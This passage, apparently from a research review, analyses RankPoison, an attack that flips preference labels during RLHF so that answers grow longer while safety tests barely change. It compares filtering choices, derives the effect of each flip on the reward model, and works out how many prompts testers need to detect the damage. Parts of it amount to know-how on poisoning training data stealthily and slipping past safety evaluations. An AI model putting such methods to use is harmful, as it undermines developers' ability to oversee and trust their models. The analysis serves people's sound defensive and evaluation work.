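To see what the filter contributes, Wang and colleagues removed it and flipped the 5 percent of pairs with the largest length gaps among all those where the shorter answer had won. The policy's answers averaged 116.12 tokens, 84 percent more than the clean model's, and were longer on 82.41 percent of prompts. The harmfulness ratio rose to 16.67 percent, more than double the clean figure and higher than Random Flip's. The clean reward model's average score for the answers fell to 2.10, the lowest of any LLaMA-7B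 policy in the main comparisons. *On the Exploitability of Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, the first version of the paper from November 2023, already reported this test and the main results.

The filter cuts the attack's effect on length by more than half, from 53 extra tokens in the average answer to 22.5. It also reduces the increase in the harmfulness ratio from 9.3 percentage points to 2.5. An attacker who cared only about running up token bills would leave the filter out, but it is useful to one who expects the developer to run a safety test before release and investigate a bad result.

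The run without the filter differs from Random Flip only in choosing the pairs with the largest length gaps instead of random ones, and that change alone raised the average length from 73.51 to 116.12 tokens. The ranking by length gap therefore makes the attack strong, while the filter keeps it comparatively harmless. None of these experiments combined the filter with a random choice, so it is unclear how much length the attacker would gain from flipping random pairs that were close in safety.

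Besides losing length, the filter requires a clean reward model. A manager at a labelling company might have the preference data but no easy way to train one, and the developer's own reward model would normally be private. Wang and colleagues report that a 7B reward model and its PPO run took about eight hours on eight A100 graphics processors. A serious attacker could manage this, though it is far more work than sorting a spreadsheet by length.

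They then replaced the reward difference with a measure that needs no training, the difference between BeaverDam-7B's harmfulness scores for the two answers in each pair. The attack worked slightly better by most measures. Answers averaged 90.76 tokens and were longer than the clean model's on 75.72 percent of prompts. The harmfulness ratio was 8.31 percent, less than a percentage point above the clean model's.

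That harmfulness figure is somewhat suspect because BeaverDam-7B was used both to filter the pairs and to grade the answers. The attacker left alone the pairs whose answers it rated very differently, which gave the poisoned policy an advantage on the test. If BeaverDam-7B misses some kind of harmful text, pairs containing it could pass the filter, and answers containing it could then pass the test. The other measures conflict. The clean reward model gave the answers an average score of 2.76, better than for any other version of the attack on this model and dataset. But the poisoned reward model picked the safer answer in only 65.40 percent of test pairs, slightly less often than the reward model from the attack with no filter.

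So although the substitute works, the experiment is weak evidence that a moderation model makes the better filter.

### Other ways to choose

An attacker who wants harmful output can instead flip the pairs with the largest score gaps, which RankPoison's filter excludes. Pathmanathan and colleagues trained a clean policy with DPO, ranked the pairs by how far that policy's implied score for the preferred answer exceeded its score for the rejected one, and flipped the pairs at the top.

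In attacks with a trigger phrase on Llama 2 7B, Pathmanathan and colleagues flipped 0.5 percent of the labels and asked GPT-4 to rate the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5. After five passes over the data, the average was 3.42 when they flipped the pairs with the widest gaps and 2.26 when they chose labels at random. The two methods are consistent because flips on wide gaps damage safety most, so an attacker who wants to preserve it would avoid them. However, they note that in earlier work with PPO, choosing the pairs with the largest reward differences had not made poisoning more efficient.

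The most influential pairs also varied with the model. When Pathmanathan and colleagues compared the top 0.5 percent for different models, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B had 22 percent in common, and Llama 2 7B shared almost none with either. An attacker who picks labels with one model may therefore choose badly for another. RankPoison seems less affected by this problem, judging by its success with BeaverDam-7B. It only has to filter out pairs that differ widely in safety, and those can be mostly the same for two models even when the most influential pairs are not.

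Both methods rank pairs by a simple score. More principled alternatives calculate how each flip would alter the trained model. In *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared the two approaches for an attacker who wants a reward model to favour or disfavour particular outputs. Their gradient-based attack treats each label as a continuous number, adjusts the numbers in the direction that most helps the attacker's goal, and converts the result back into flips. The simpler attack flips the labels of the pairs that most resemble the target outputs.

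The best method varied by domain, but the simple ranking was often competitive and sometimes clearly better. This suggests that RankPoison's simplicity is not an obvious weakness. In the safety experiments with LLaMA-7B, flipping 0.3 percent of the labels was enough for nearly 100 percent success. Raising the score of chosen outputs is a narrower task than changing how a model writes in general, so this percentage is weak evidence about how many labels must be flipped to change response length.

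Theoretical work may eventually lead to a better way to choose flips. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* proves that in a simplified form of DPO, flipping a label changes the gradient by an amount that does not depend on the policy's current parameters. An attacker could then calculate the effects of many flips in advance and look for a set that adds up to the desired change, whereas RankPoison chooses flips without accounting for their combined effect.

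### Other models and a second dataset

Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison on two other models, LLaMA-13B and OPT-6.7B (an openly available model from 2022). They also tried a second preference dataset, hh-rlhf. Each entry below gives the mean answer length in tokens and, where they reported it for all three conditions, the harmfulness ratio.

| Experiment | Clean | Random Flip | RankPoison |
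|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B | 68.28; 4.71% | 76.26; 12.11% | 84.53; 5.37% |
| OPT-6.7B | 54.58 | 56.56 | 60.89 |
| hh-rlhf | 42.34; 20.75% | 42.49; 27.81% | 55.12; 20.42% |

The LLaMA-13B results best support the claim that an attacker can lengthen answers while preserving safety training. Answers grew by 24 percent, less than on the 7B model, and the harmfulness ratio rose by only 0.7 percentage points. Random Flip added half as many tokens and more than doubled the ratio. Two sizes of LLaMA are too few to conclude that the attack does less damage to safety in larger models, but the result does not suggest that the method stops working as models grow.

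For the harmlessness part of hh-rlhf, by contrast, crowdworkers tried to draw harmful text out of a model and at each turn picked the more harmful of two responses, according to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Harmlessness training treats the other response as the preferred one. On this data, RankPoison lengthened answers by 30 percent without raising the harmfulness ratio. Random Flip didn't change their length but still made the model more harmful, so the attack worked here only when the flipped labels were carefully chosen.

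The clean model on hh-rlhf was not very safe. A fifth of its answers were harmful, and its reward model picked the safer answer in only about 60 percent of test pairs. An attack that leaves such a model no worse has preserved little safety. But the model could have become worse, since Random Flip raised the share of harmful answers by seven percentage points.

RankPoison worked less well on OPT-6.7B. It added 6.3 tokens to the average answer, or 12 percent, and the poisoned model wrote more than the clean one on only 50.20 percent of prompts. Poisoning had also barely changed the reward model, which preferred the longer answer in 39.00 percent of test pairs with clean labels and 40.16 percent with poisoned ones. On LLaMA-7B, that share rose by almost nine percentage points. Wang and colleagues do not explain the difference. Flipping 5 percent of the labels therefore does not always make a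 model write much longer answers. The experiment does not show whether safety would have held, because Wang and colleagues reported only length for the attacks on OPT-6.7B. They had decided that the model was a poor basis for safety training after finding that it gave harmful answers to 40.97 percent of prompts even when trained with clean labels.

These results are from 2023 and 2024, on models with at most 13 billion parameters, the largest that Wang and colleagues had the resources to train. Developers today work with much larger models and with training pipelines that mix many kinds of data. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues later applied RankPoison with the same settings to models trained with DPO and again got longer answers (*Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, 2025), but their largest model also had 13 billion parameters.

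## Why answers can grow longer while refusals stay

RankPoison flips labels on pairs whose answers differ a lot in length but little in safety. The effect of each flip on the reward model determines whether the language model learns to write more without learning to refuse less. If the reward model is simple enough, one can calculate this effect exactly.

### What one flip does to the reward model

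Suppose the reward model is linear. It describes each answer by a list of numbers called features, $\psi(x,y)$, such as the answer's length and a rating of its harmlessness. The score is a weighted sum of them, $r_\phi(x,y) = \phi^\top\psi(x,y)$, and training adjusts only the weights $\phi$. Let $\delta = \psi(x,y_w) - \psi(x,y_l)$ be the feature difference between the originally preferred answer and the rejected one. The loss on the pair is $-\log\sigma(\phi^\top\delta)$ before the flip and $-\log\sigma(-\phi^\top\delta)$ after it. The gradients of these losses, which give the effect of a small change in each weight, are

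$$g = -\sigma(-\phi^\top\delta)\,\delta \qquad\text{and}\qquad \tilde g = \sigma(\phi^\top\delta)\,\delta$$

Since $\sigma(z)+\sigma(-z)=1$ for any $z$, subtracting one from the other gives

$$\tilde g - g = \big[\sigma(\phi^\top\delta)+\sigma(-\phi^\top\delta)\big]\,\delta = \delta$$

The weights have dropped out. A flip shifts the gradient by the feature difference of the two answers, whatever the reward model has learned so far. Training moves the weights against the gradient, so the flip pushes them by $-\delta$, towards the features of the newly preferred answer. The pushes from several flips simply add up. (If the loss is an average over $n$ pairs, each push is $\delta/n$ in size, which changes nothing in the comparison between flips.)

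Yang, Xu and Lai prove the DPO version in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* and give the reward-model version in an appendix. Their DPO theorem covers log-linear policies, in which the log-probability of an answer is a weighted sum of its features plus a constant for each prompt. For these policies, a flip shifts the gradient by $\beta\delta$.

Pathmanathan and colleagues found that a lower $\beta$ makes models easier to poison. This seems to conflict with the factor $\beta$, since a lower value weakens the push from each poisoned label. But it weakens the push from every clean label too, and the policy must move further before its implied scores fit the labels. In the log-linear case, without any other regularisation, halving $\beta$ doubles the distance between the weights of the clean and poisoned policies.

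For a neural network, the shift is the difference between the gradients of the two scores, $\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y_w) - \nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y_l)$, which generally changes as the network trains. Yang, Xu and Lai point out that an attacker would then have to compute gradients for every pair. Even if a set of flips made the gradient zero at the attacker's chosen parameters, training might not end there. For language models, the linear result can therefore suggest which direction the flips push the model, but it cannot predict the final model.

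### An example with two features

Suppose a reward model scores answers on two features, length and harmlessness. An attacker flips the labels on ten pairs so that the longer answer is preferred. If each longer answer is one unit longer and 0.05 units less harmless, the flips raise the length weight by 10 and lower the harmlessness weight by 0.5. If each were a full unit less harmless, the length weight would still rise by 10, but the harmlessness weight would fall by 10, twenty times as much. This is why RankPoison looks for pairs whose answers are nearly tied on harmlessness.

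These pushes are not the final changes in the weights, because the clean labels push back. For small changes, the weights settle at a distance of about $\Delta\phi = H^{-1}p$ from their clean values, where $p$ is the total push and $H$ is the curvature of the clean loss, which measures how quickly the opposing push grows. Suppose that

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 100 & -30 \\ -30 & 100 \end{pmatrix}$$

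The negative entries represent a dataset in which longer answers tend to be less harmless. The near-ties, with $p = (10, -0.5)$, then raise the length weight by 0.11 and the harmlessness weight by 0.03. The other ten flips, with $p = (10, -10)$, raise the length weight by 0.08 and lower the harmlessness weight by 0.08.

The near-ties leave the harmlessness weight slightly higher because a reward model that starts to favour length will misrank clean pairs in which the longer answer is the harmful one, and training on those pairs raises the weight. Something similar might have happened in Wang and colleagues' experiment, where the clean reward model gave the poisoned policy's answers slightly higher scores than the clean policy's. However, a real reward model has thousands of features, so this calculation shows only that such an effect is possible.

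RankPoison also cannot measure harmlessness separately, because its filter uses the size of the whole score gap, $|\phi^\top\delta|$, and length may contribute to that gap. If the clean reward model scores long answers lower for their length, a longer but safer answer can score about the same as a shorter one. The pair would pass the filter, and flipping its label would reward safety as well as length.

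### A reward model that looks neutral about length

After poisoning, the reward model appeared neutral about length, scoring the longer answer higher in 50.17 percent of test pairs, yet the policy's answers grew by 36 percent. Several explanations are possible, and Wang and colleagues' experiments do not distinguish between them.

Scoring the longer answer higher 50 percent of the time isn't really neutral on this dataset. If the shorter answer is usually safer, a reward model that judged safety perfectly and ignored length would score the longer answer higher less than half the time. A rate of 50 percent could therefore mean that the model favours length when safety is equal.

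The accuracy figures offer some support for this. After poisoning, the longer answer won 8.65 percentage points more often, while accuracy on safety fell by only 0.97 points. If both figures come from the same test pairs, 3.8 points of the longer answer's gain came from pairs in which it was safer and 4.8 points from pairs in which it was less safe. The new preference for length was therefore almost as likely to correct a safety judgment as to spoil one, as one would expect if it mostly decided close calls. Without the filter, the corresponding gains were 3.0 and 7.2 points, so most of the gain came from pairs in which the longer answer was less safe.

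The size of the score differences could also matter. The test only counts which answer scores higher, but PPO responds to how much higher it scores. If longer answers win half of all pairs by 2 points and lose the other half by 0.5, the test shows no preference for length, but longer answers score 0.75 points higher on average. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution* that multiplying every score by a constant leaves all rankings unchanged but has the same effect on the policy as dividing $\beta$ by that constant. Two reward models that rank all answers the same way can therefore produce different policies.

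Another possibility is that the reward model scores the policy's own answers differently from the test pairs. The test set contains many harmful answers, whereas the policy writes more refusals as training proceeds. A reward model could favor neither long nor short answers across the test set and still score long refusals higher than short ones.

Lamparth and colleagues prove a theorem about corrections that remove one bias, such as a preference for length, from a reward model. They construct four cases with the same reward model, correction and test results, differing only in the reference model from which the policy starts. After training, the correction improves the answers in one case and makes them worse in another. Any score computed on the fixed test set is the same in all four cases, even if the tester knows the true reward of every answer. The theorem is not about poisoning, but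 it gives a good reason to distrust the 50.17 percent figure as a forecast of what the policy will do.

The 36 percent is measured against the clean policy, not against the fine-tuned model both policies started from. The clean reward model tended to score short answers higher, so PPO may have shortened the clean policy's answers. Poisoning could then have produced a gap by removing this pressure, without adding a reward for length. This may explain part of the difference, but it fits poorly with what happened when Wang and colleagues trained for longer.

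### What longer training did

When Wang and colleagues ran two or three passes of PPO instead of one with the same poisoned reward model, the policy's answers became longer and less harmful. The continued growth suggests that the reward model favored longer answers and was not just indifferent to length.

The result makes more sense if the poisoned reward model rewards both length and safety. It still picked the safer answer in 69 percent of test pairs, so further training had a signal for safety as well as length. Wang and colleagues conclude that longer PPO training makes a model more vulnerable to their attack. A developer who trained for longer to reduce harmful answers could improve the safety results while also strengthening the behaviour the attacker wanted.

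The fall in harmful answers does not show that poisoning became harmless, because the experiment compares poisoned policies only with one another. A clean policy might have improved as much or more with the same extra training.

Wang and colleagues also varied the number of passes used to train the reward model, keeping PPO at one pass. Two passes, their default, led to the longest and least harmful answers. With one pass, the reward model favoured long answers most strongly, but the policy produced the shortest answers.

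The test accuracies reveal little, as two of their other reward models show. One comes from the attack without a filter, and the other from the attack that filtered with the moderation model BeaverDam-7B.

| | No filter | BeaverDam-7B filter |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model scores the longer answer higher | 51.67% | 51.47% |
| Reward model scores the safer answer higher | 65.76% | 65.40% |
| Policy's mean answer length (tokens) | 116.12 | 90.76 |
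| Policy's harmfulness ratio | 16.67% | 8.31% |

The reward models look almost identical, but one policy produced harmful answers twice as often as the other. Chance and BeaverDam-7B's double role as filter and grader may explain some of the difference, but inferring a policy's safety from its reward model's accuracy would still be unwise. Lamparth and colleagues cite a similar case from 2024, in which the reward model with the highest score on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, produced the weakest PPO policy. They recommend using a reward model to select or train on answers from at least two starting models, then measuring how those answers change.

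### Length bias without an attacker

Preference training often lengthens answers even when nobody has tampered with the labels. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied this in *A Long Way to Go*, using LLaMA-7B and three datasets meant to teach helpfulness. WebGPT contains human judgments of answers to general questions, Stack uses votes on technical answers from Stack Exchange, and RLCD consists of synthetic conversations.

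| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer was preferred | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Mean length before preference training (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Mean length after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Mean length after DPO | 164 | 248 | 68 |
| Share of PPO's reward gain not explained by length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

For the last row, Singhal and colleagues grouped answers into bands of 20 tokens and measured how much the reward improved within each band. On WebGPT, almost all the improvement came from answers moving into longer bands. They also replaced the reward model with a formula that scored answers by how close they were to a target length. Language models acting as annotators preferred the resulting WebGPT answers to the original model's 56 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for ordinary PPO. These annotators may have favoured long answers,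 so the result is better evidence of the shortcomings of such comparisons than of the quality of the answers.

The WebGPT figures are especially relevant to poisoning because a slight preference for longer answers in the labels had a large effect on the reward model. The longer answer won only 55.7 percent of pairs, yet when the reward model scored several answers to the same prompt, the correlation between score and length was 0.72. Every RankPoison flip turns a win for the shorter answer into a win for the longer one, so flipping 5 percent of the labels raises the longer answers' share of wins by 5 percentage points. That is close to the 5.7 points by which longer answers exceeded an even split in WebGPT, although Wang and colleagues started from labels that probably favored shorter answers.

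Singhal and colleagues found that their reward models had low confidence on most training pairs. The models' confident predictions tended to be on pairs where length favored the same response, even when the prediction was wrong. The researchers suggest that a few easy, length-biased examples may dominate training. If harmlessness data work the same way, RankPoison's flips could have more influence than their 5 percent share suggests, because it favors pairs with large length gaps. This is speculative, since neither study traced the influence of individual flips.

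Whether PPO lengthens answers depends on the reward. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the Stack data so that longer and shorter answers won equally often, the policy's answers shrank from 203 to 148 tokens. Balancing did much less on RLCD, where the correlation between score and length fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. A reward model trained on balanced data can therefore still favor longer answers, which is another reason for caution about the 50.17 percent figure.

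DPO can favour length without a separate reward model. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that DPO's gradient raises the log-probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. If the preferred answers are systematically longer, training encourages verbosity. RankPoison's flips create more pairs in which the preferred answer is longer, which is consistent with the longer answers Kusaka and colleagues obtained when they applied the attack to DPO.

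Newer reward models do not all prefer long answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on school mathematics problems, using a wrong answer, a concise correct answer and a wordy version of the same correct answer for each problem. The concise answers averaged 171 words and the wordy ones 477. A reward model unaffected by length should prefer each correct version to the wrong answer equally often.

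All five reward models failed this test. The oldest design, based on a model called DeBERTa, did no better than chance when the correct answer was concise but usually chose the correct answer when it was wordy. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a wordy correct one. Fein and colleagues suggest that efforts to remove the preference for long answers had gone too far. An attacker would have to overcome the bias toward concise answers before such a model rewarded length, as Wang and colleagues had to with their harmlessness labels.

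Severe length inflation still occurs. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that RLHF with the standard form of GRPO doubled the average answer length of Qwen3-8B, an open model, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens on a set of chat prompts. Answers grew throughout training. RankPoison's 36 percent increase is modest by comparison, so a developer who noticed it could easily blame ordinary length bias.

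### When length and safety are linked

Wang and colleagues' claim that length is "orthogonal" to safety is doubtful for preference data. Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on Anthropic's harmlessness data and found that longer answers tended to score lower, with a correlation of about −0.3. PPO with that reward model did not lengthen answers. They find this unsurprising because refusals are often both short and harmless. An attacker who wants longer answers without more harm must therefore search for pairs that break this pattern.

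Longer answers also have more room for something harmful. As a crude model, suppose every token has the same small chance of making an answer harmful. The clean policy gave harmful answers to 7.41 percent of prompts with an average length of 63.10 tokens, so one would expect 9.9 percent at RankPoison's average of 85.63 tokens. Wang and colleagues measured 9.90 percent. The added length alone could explain the whole increase, although the close match is probably a coincidence. For Random Flip, the same calculation gives 8.6 percent, well below the measured 13.65 percent, so its flips must have damaged safety in some other way. On the hh-rlhf dataset, the calculation predicts that RankPoison would raise the harmful share to 26 percent, but the measured figure was 20.42 percent, so longer answers are evidently not always more harmful.

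Whether longer answers stay safe probably depends largely on what the extra words contain. The poisoned answer to the bomb question mostly repeated its warnings, but repetition can lengthen a refusal only so much. Under stronger pressure to write more, a policy might repeat itself endlessly or start adding substance, which could be dangerous on a borderline question about chemicals or medicines. The run without a filter had the longest answers and the most harm, but it cannot test this idea because its flipped preferences also directly rewarded less safe answers. A better test would increase the pressure on length while using only pairs that independent judges rated equally safe.

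Training a model to change the length of its answers can also affect other behaviour. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and subtracted a penalty for each token from the reward. With the strongest penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56 to 41 percent. Training without the penalty caused neither change. They suggest that penalising length discourages hedging, which reward models treat as a lack of confidence. RankPoison makes answers longer instead, but its side effects are not necessarily the opposite of these.

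Lengthening answers while preserving refusals may be hardest when one label covers both helpfulness and harmlessness. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by training only on harmlessness judgments. With a combined label, a long answer might be much more helpful and much more harmful than a short one, yet receive nearly the same overall score. RankPoison's filter would treat the pair as a near-tie, and flipping the label would reward harm along with length. An attacker could avoid this by filtering with a separate measure of safety, such as a moderation model's score.

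## How stealth is measured, and what the tests miss

Wang and colleagues wanted their attack, RankPoison, to be stealthy as well as effective. To count as stealthy, the poisoned model should still do well in safety tests, since a steep drop would reveal the attack. But a developer could also notice an attack in the preference data, the training statistics or the model's everyday answers, and RankPoison is harder to detect in some of these than in others.

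Poisoned preference data is hard to spot because flipping a preference label changes no text and honest annotators often disagree. Reading the data would not be enough anyway, because harmless-looking preference pairs can also weaken a model's refusals, as Yoon, Jeung and colleagues found in *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026).

The training statistics also look ordinary. The poisoned reward model picked the safer answer in test pairs only about one percentage point less often than the clean one. If the clean reward model scores two answers almost equally, its loss on that pair is close to 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) whether or not the label was flipped.

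Anyone who logs the average length of the model's everyday answers can notice the attack, because that average rises by a third. The poisoned model wrote a longer answer than the clean model on 73.10 percent of prompts. A tester with a clean model for comparison would need only about 35 prompts to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a share that high with a sign test, which checks whether one side wins more than half the time. A developer without a clean model could compare the new model with the previous release. The case for calling RankPoison stealthy therefore rests mainly on the safety tests.

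### What the three safety measures can miss

Wang and colleagues' first measure is the reward model's safety accuracy, which evaluates the reward model, not the policy. As the Random Flip results showed, the two can differ widely.

In their backdoor experiment, they flipped labels only on prompts containing the word "How". A tester who relied on the reward model's accuracy would have looked for the damage among the wrong prompts. On prompts with "How", accuracy fell from 70.97 to 60.15 percent, but the policy's harmfulness ratio rose only from 1.87 to 2.61 percent. On the other prompts, accuracy rose slightly, from 69.72 to 70.09 percent, while the harmfulness ratio rose from 8.49 to 14.26 percent.

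The composition of the data may explain part of this. If both answers in most PKU-SafeRLHF pairs are unsafe, as the check with GPT-4o-mini suggested, accuracy mostly measures whether the reward model can pick the less harmful one. It is weak evidence of whether the model scores a refusal well above a harmful answer, which matters more when the policy could write either.

The second measure is the average score that the clean reward model gives to the policy's answers. This average can rise even as the worst answers get worse. RankPoison raised it by 0.15, and the same rise would result if one answer in 40 lost four points and each of the others gained 0.26. The scores also have no fixed scale. The clean 13B model averaged only 1.56 but gave fewer harmful answers than the clean 7B model, so a score is meaningful only when compared with others from the same experiment. In the main attack, this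 reward model also filtered the pairs, which raises the same doubt as BeaverDam-7B's double role.

The harmfulness ratio is the most direct of the three because it measures what the policy writes. But it counts every answer above the moderation model's threshold equally, whether the answer contains a mild insult or working instructions for a weapon. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured how often models complied with unsafe requests separately from how toxic their answers were. Ordinary fine-tuning made a small Llama model comply with more unsafe requests, but when it complied with requests for hate speech, the average toxicity of its answers changed much less. In a Mistral model, average and maximum toxicity both rose.

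The ratio also depends on the moderation model judging both policies by the same standard. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, argues that an imperfect judge is good enough for comparing a model before and after a change, because its errors cancel as long as they stay the same. That is doubtful when an attack changes how a model writes. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) reports that some safety judges passed more unsafe answers after another model rewrote them in a storytelling style. According to *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), judges validated on one model's answers became less reliable on another's, and many did little better than guessing. Wang and colleagues do not report checking whether BeaverDam-7B treats long and short answers alike.

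### Perplexity, helpfulness and judges that like long answers

Wang and colleagues ran further checks to see whether the attack had damaged the model in some other way. One was perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a given text:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big)$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the text and $\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability the model gives each token after seeing the prompt and the tokens before it. On GPT-4's answers to the questions in AlpacaEval, a common test set, the poisoned model's perplexity was 5.80 and the clean model's was 5.81.

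The perplexity result is good evidence that the poisoned model still handles language normally, but the test could hardly have detected the attack. Perplexity is computed on fixed text, so it doesn't measure how much the model writes on its own. A tendency to write too much would show up mainly at the point where an answer ends. If the poisoned model gave the end of a 200-token answer half the probability that the clean model did, and gave the same probability to every other token, perplexity would rise only from 5.81 to 5.83.

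GPT-4 also compared the two models' answers for helpfulness. The poisoned model won on 17.78 percent of the test questions, lost on 11.61 percent and tied on 70.61 percent. Wang and colleagues conclude that the attack preserves helpfulness. However, they asked GPT-4 to rate "helpfulness and level of detail", though with priority to helpfulness. This gave the poisoned model an advantage, because its answers were longer and longer answers usually have more detail. The many ties suggest that the advantage was limited.

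Other judges might have been more generous. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five language models 50 pairs of answers with equivalent content, in which one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other. That is roughly the ratio between the two answers to the bomb question. An unbiased judge should call each pair a tie. Soumik subtracted the share of pairs in which a judge preferred the shorter answer from the share in which it preferred the longer one:

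| Judge | Bias towards longer answers |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 |

Suppose a developer used a judge with a length bias of +0.40 to compare the clean model with the poisoned one, whose responses were longer on 73 percent of prompts and shorter on the rest. If the bias were as strong for smaller differences in length, the judge would prefer the poisoned model by about 18 percentage points even if the extra words didn't improve its responses. The developer would then have a reason to release the poisoned model as an improvement.

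Human raters also favoured longer responses in the spoken dialogues of *MTalk-Bench* (2025), with a bias of 12.9 percent compared with 17.3 percent for the language models, so using them does not fully solve the problem. A tester can measure a judge's length bias beforehand. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) splits test pairs by whether the better answer is longer or shorter, and defines length bias as the difference in the judge's accuracy between the two groups. Other methods remove the effect of length from a comparison. They stop a poisoned model from gaining credit for longer answers, but they also hide the length inflation itself, so a tester should report average length alongside the corrected result.

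In Wang and colleagues' last check, GPT-4 judged 47.77 percent of the poisoned answers to be both longer and as harmless. Since 73.10 percent were longer, GPT-4 must have rejected about a third of the longer ones, either because it thought them less harmless or because it misjudged their length. This makes the attack look much less stealthy than the 2.5-percentage-point rise in the harmfulness ratio does. But the result is hard to interpret, because one yes-or-no question covered both properties and there is no baseline. Kaplan's remedy is a null test, which compares two independent samples of answers from the same model. If GPT-4 had also judged many of the clean model's longer answers less harmless than its shorter answers to the same prompts, the 47.77 percent would be weaker evidence that poisoning made the answers more harmful.

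### How large a change counts as preserved

Wang and colleagues describe the poisoned 7B model as only slightly less safe than the clean one. Its harmfulness ratio rose from 7.41 to 9.90 percent, which is roughly a third more harmful answers, or about 25,000 more per million prompts like those in the test. How serious the increase is depends on what those answers contain, and a tester may or may not notice it.

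Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the standard formula for the number of prompts $N$ that a tester needs to put to each model:

$$N = k\,\frac{v_A+v_B-2\rho\sqrt{v_A v_B}}{(p_A-p_B)^2}, \qquad v_A = p_A(1-p_A), \quad v_B = p_B(1-p_B)$$

The two models' rates of harmful answers are $p_A$ and $p_B$, and $v_A$ and $v_B$ are the variances of a single result from each model. The value of $k$ depends on the chance of a false alarm the tester accepts and on the power, which is the chance of detecting a real difference. Testers usually choose 5 percent and 80 percent, for which the normal distribution gives $k = (1.960+0.842)^2 \approx 7.85$. The correlation $\rho$ measures how much the two models tend to fail on the same prompts. If the tester gives each model its own random sample of prompts, $\rho$ is zero.

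For the 7B model with independent samples, this gives

$$N = \frac{7.85\times(0.0741\times 0.9259+0.0990\times 0.9010)}{(0.0990-0.0741)^2} \approx 2{,}000$$

The same calculation for Wang and colleagues' other results puts a number on the stealth that careful selection buys.

| Comparison with the clean model | Change in harmfulness ratio | Prompts needed per model |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, no filter | 7.41% to 16.67% | 190 |
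| 7B, Random Flip | 7.41% to 13.65% | 380 |
| 7B, RankPoison | 7.41% to 9.90% | 2,000 |
| 7B, RankPoison filtered with BeaverDam-7B | 7.41% to 8.31% | 14,000 |
| 13B, Random Flip | 4.71% to 12.11% | 220 |
| 13B, RankPoison | 4.71% to 5.37% | 17,200 |

Many safety tests are far smaller than 2,000 prompts. Fraser and colleagues used the 440 basic prompts of SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests. With a test of that size, a developer would miss a change like the one in the 7B model about three times in four. Kaplan estimated that his test of 35 harmful requests could reliably detect only changes of 11 to 23 percentage points. The figures assume one measure of safety. A developer who tracked 20 measures, with a stricter criterion for each to keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5 percent, would need about 3,800 prompts for the 7B comparison.

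Giving both models the same prompts makes the test more sensitive. Suppose that out of 1,000 shared prompts, the clean model gives harmful answers to 74 and the poisoned model to 99, with 50 prompts in common. McNemar's test sets aside those 50 and the prompts that both models handled well, since neither group helps show which model is safer. That leaves 24 prompts on which only the clean model failed and 49 on which only the poisoned model did. If the models were equally safe, these 73 prompts would split about evenly, and a split this uneven would come up only about once in 200 tests.

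Across 40 comparisons on a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that the paired design needed a median of 2.15 times fewer prompts. With the same reduction, the two RankPoison changes would take about 930 and 8,000 prompts to detect. The reduction depends on how much the two models' failures overlap, and leaderboard results don't establish how much they overlap on harmful requests. The calculation also assumes that the prompts are independent. A test with many variations on a few themes has a smaller effective sample size than its number of prompts.

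A test that finds no significant difference does not show that safety held. Kaplan suggests reporting an equivalence bound, the smallest range centered on zero that contains the 90 percent confidence interval for the change. If Wang and colleagues had tested each 13B model on 1,000 separate prompts, the interval for the 0.66-point rise would run from about −0.9 to 2.3 points. They could then have claimed only that the rate of harmful answers rose by no more than 2.3 points, half the clean model's rate.

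They do not say how many prompts they used. The percentages they report for prompts containing "How" are all consistent with a set of 268 prompts, in which the clean model would have given five harmful answers and the poisoned model seven. A difference of two answers is too small to show whether safety held.

### Variation between training runs

Using more prompts measures the difference between two particular models more precisely, but two models can differ even when nobody has tampered with the data. Training depends on random choices, such as the order of the examples, which developers control with a number called a seed. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned small models on ordinary instructions, five times for each combination of model and dataset, changing only the seed. In the most extreme case, the share of unsafe requests that the models fulfilled ranged from 73 to 82 percent. Part of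 that spread came from randomness in how the models generated their answers. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) cites work by Larsen in which repeated sampling changed a model's safety decision on about a quarter of prompts.

Other results varied less between runs. Kaplan's repeated fine-tunes agreed within their margins of error. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), the rate of harmful answers differed by at most 2.3 percentage points between two seeds. That is almost as large as the 2.5 points that RankPoison added to the 7B model's harmfulness ratio. None of these experiments used PPO, so the variation in Wang and colleagues' setting could be larger or smaller.

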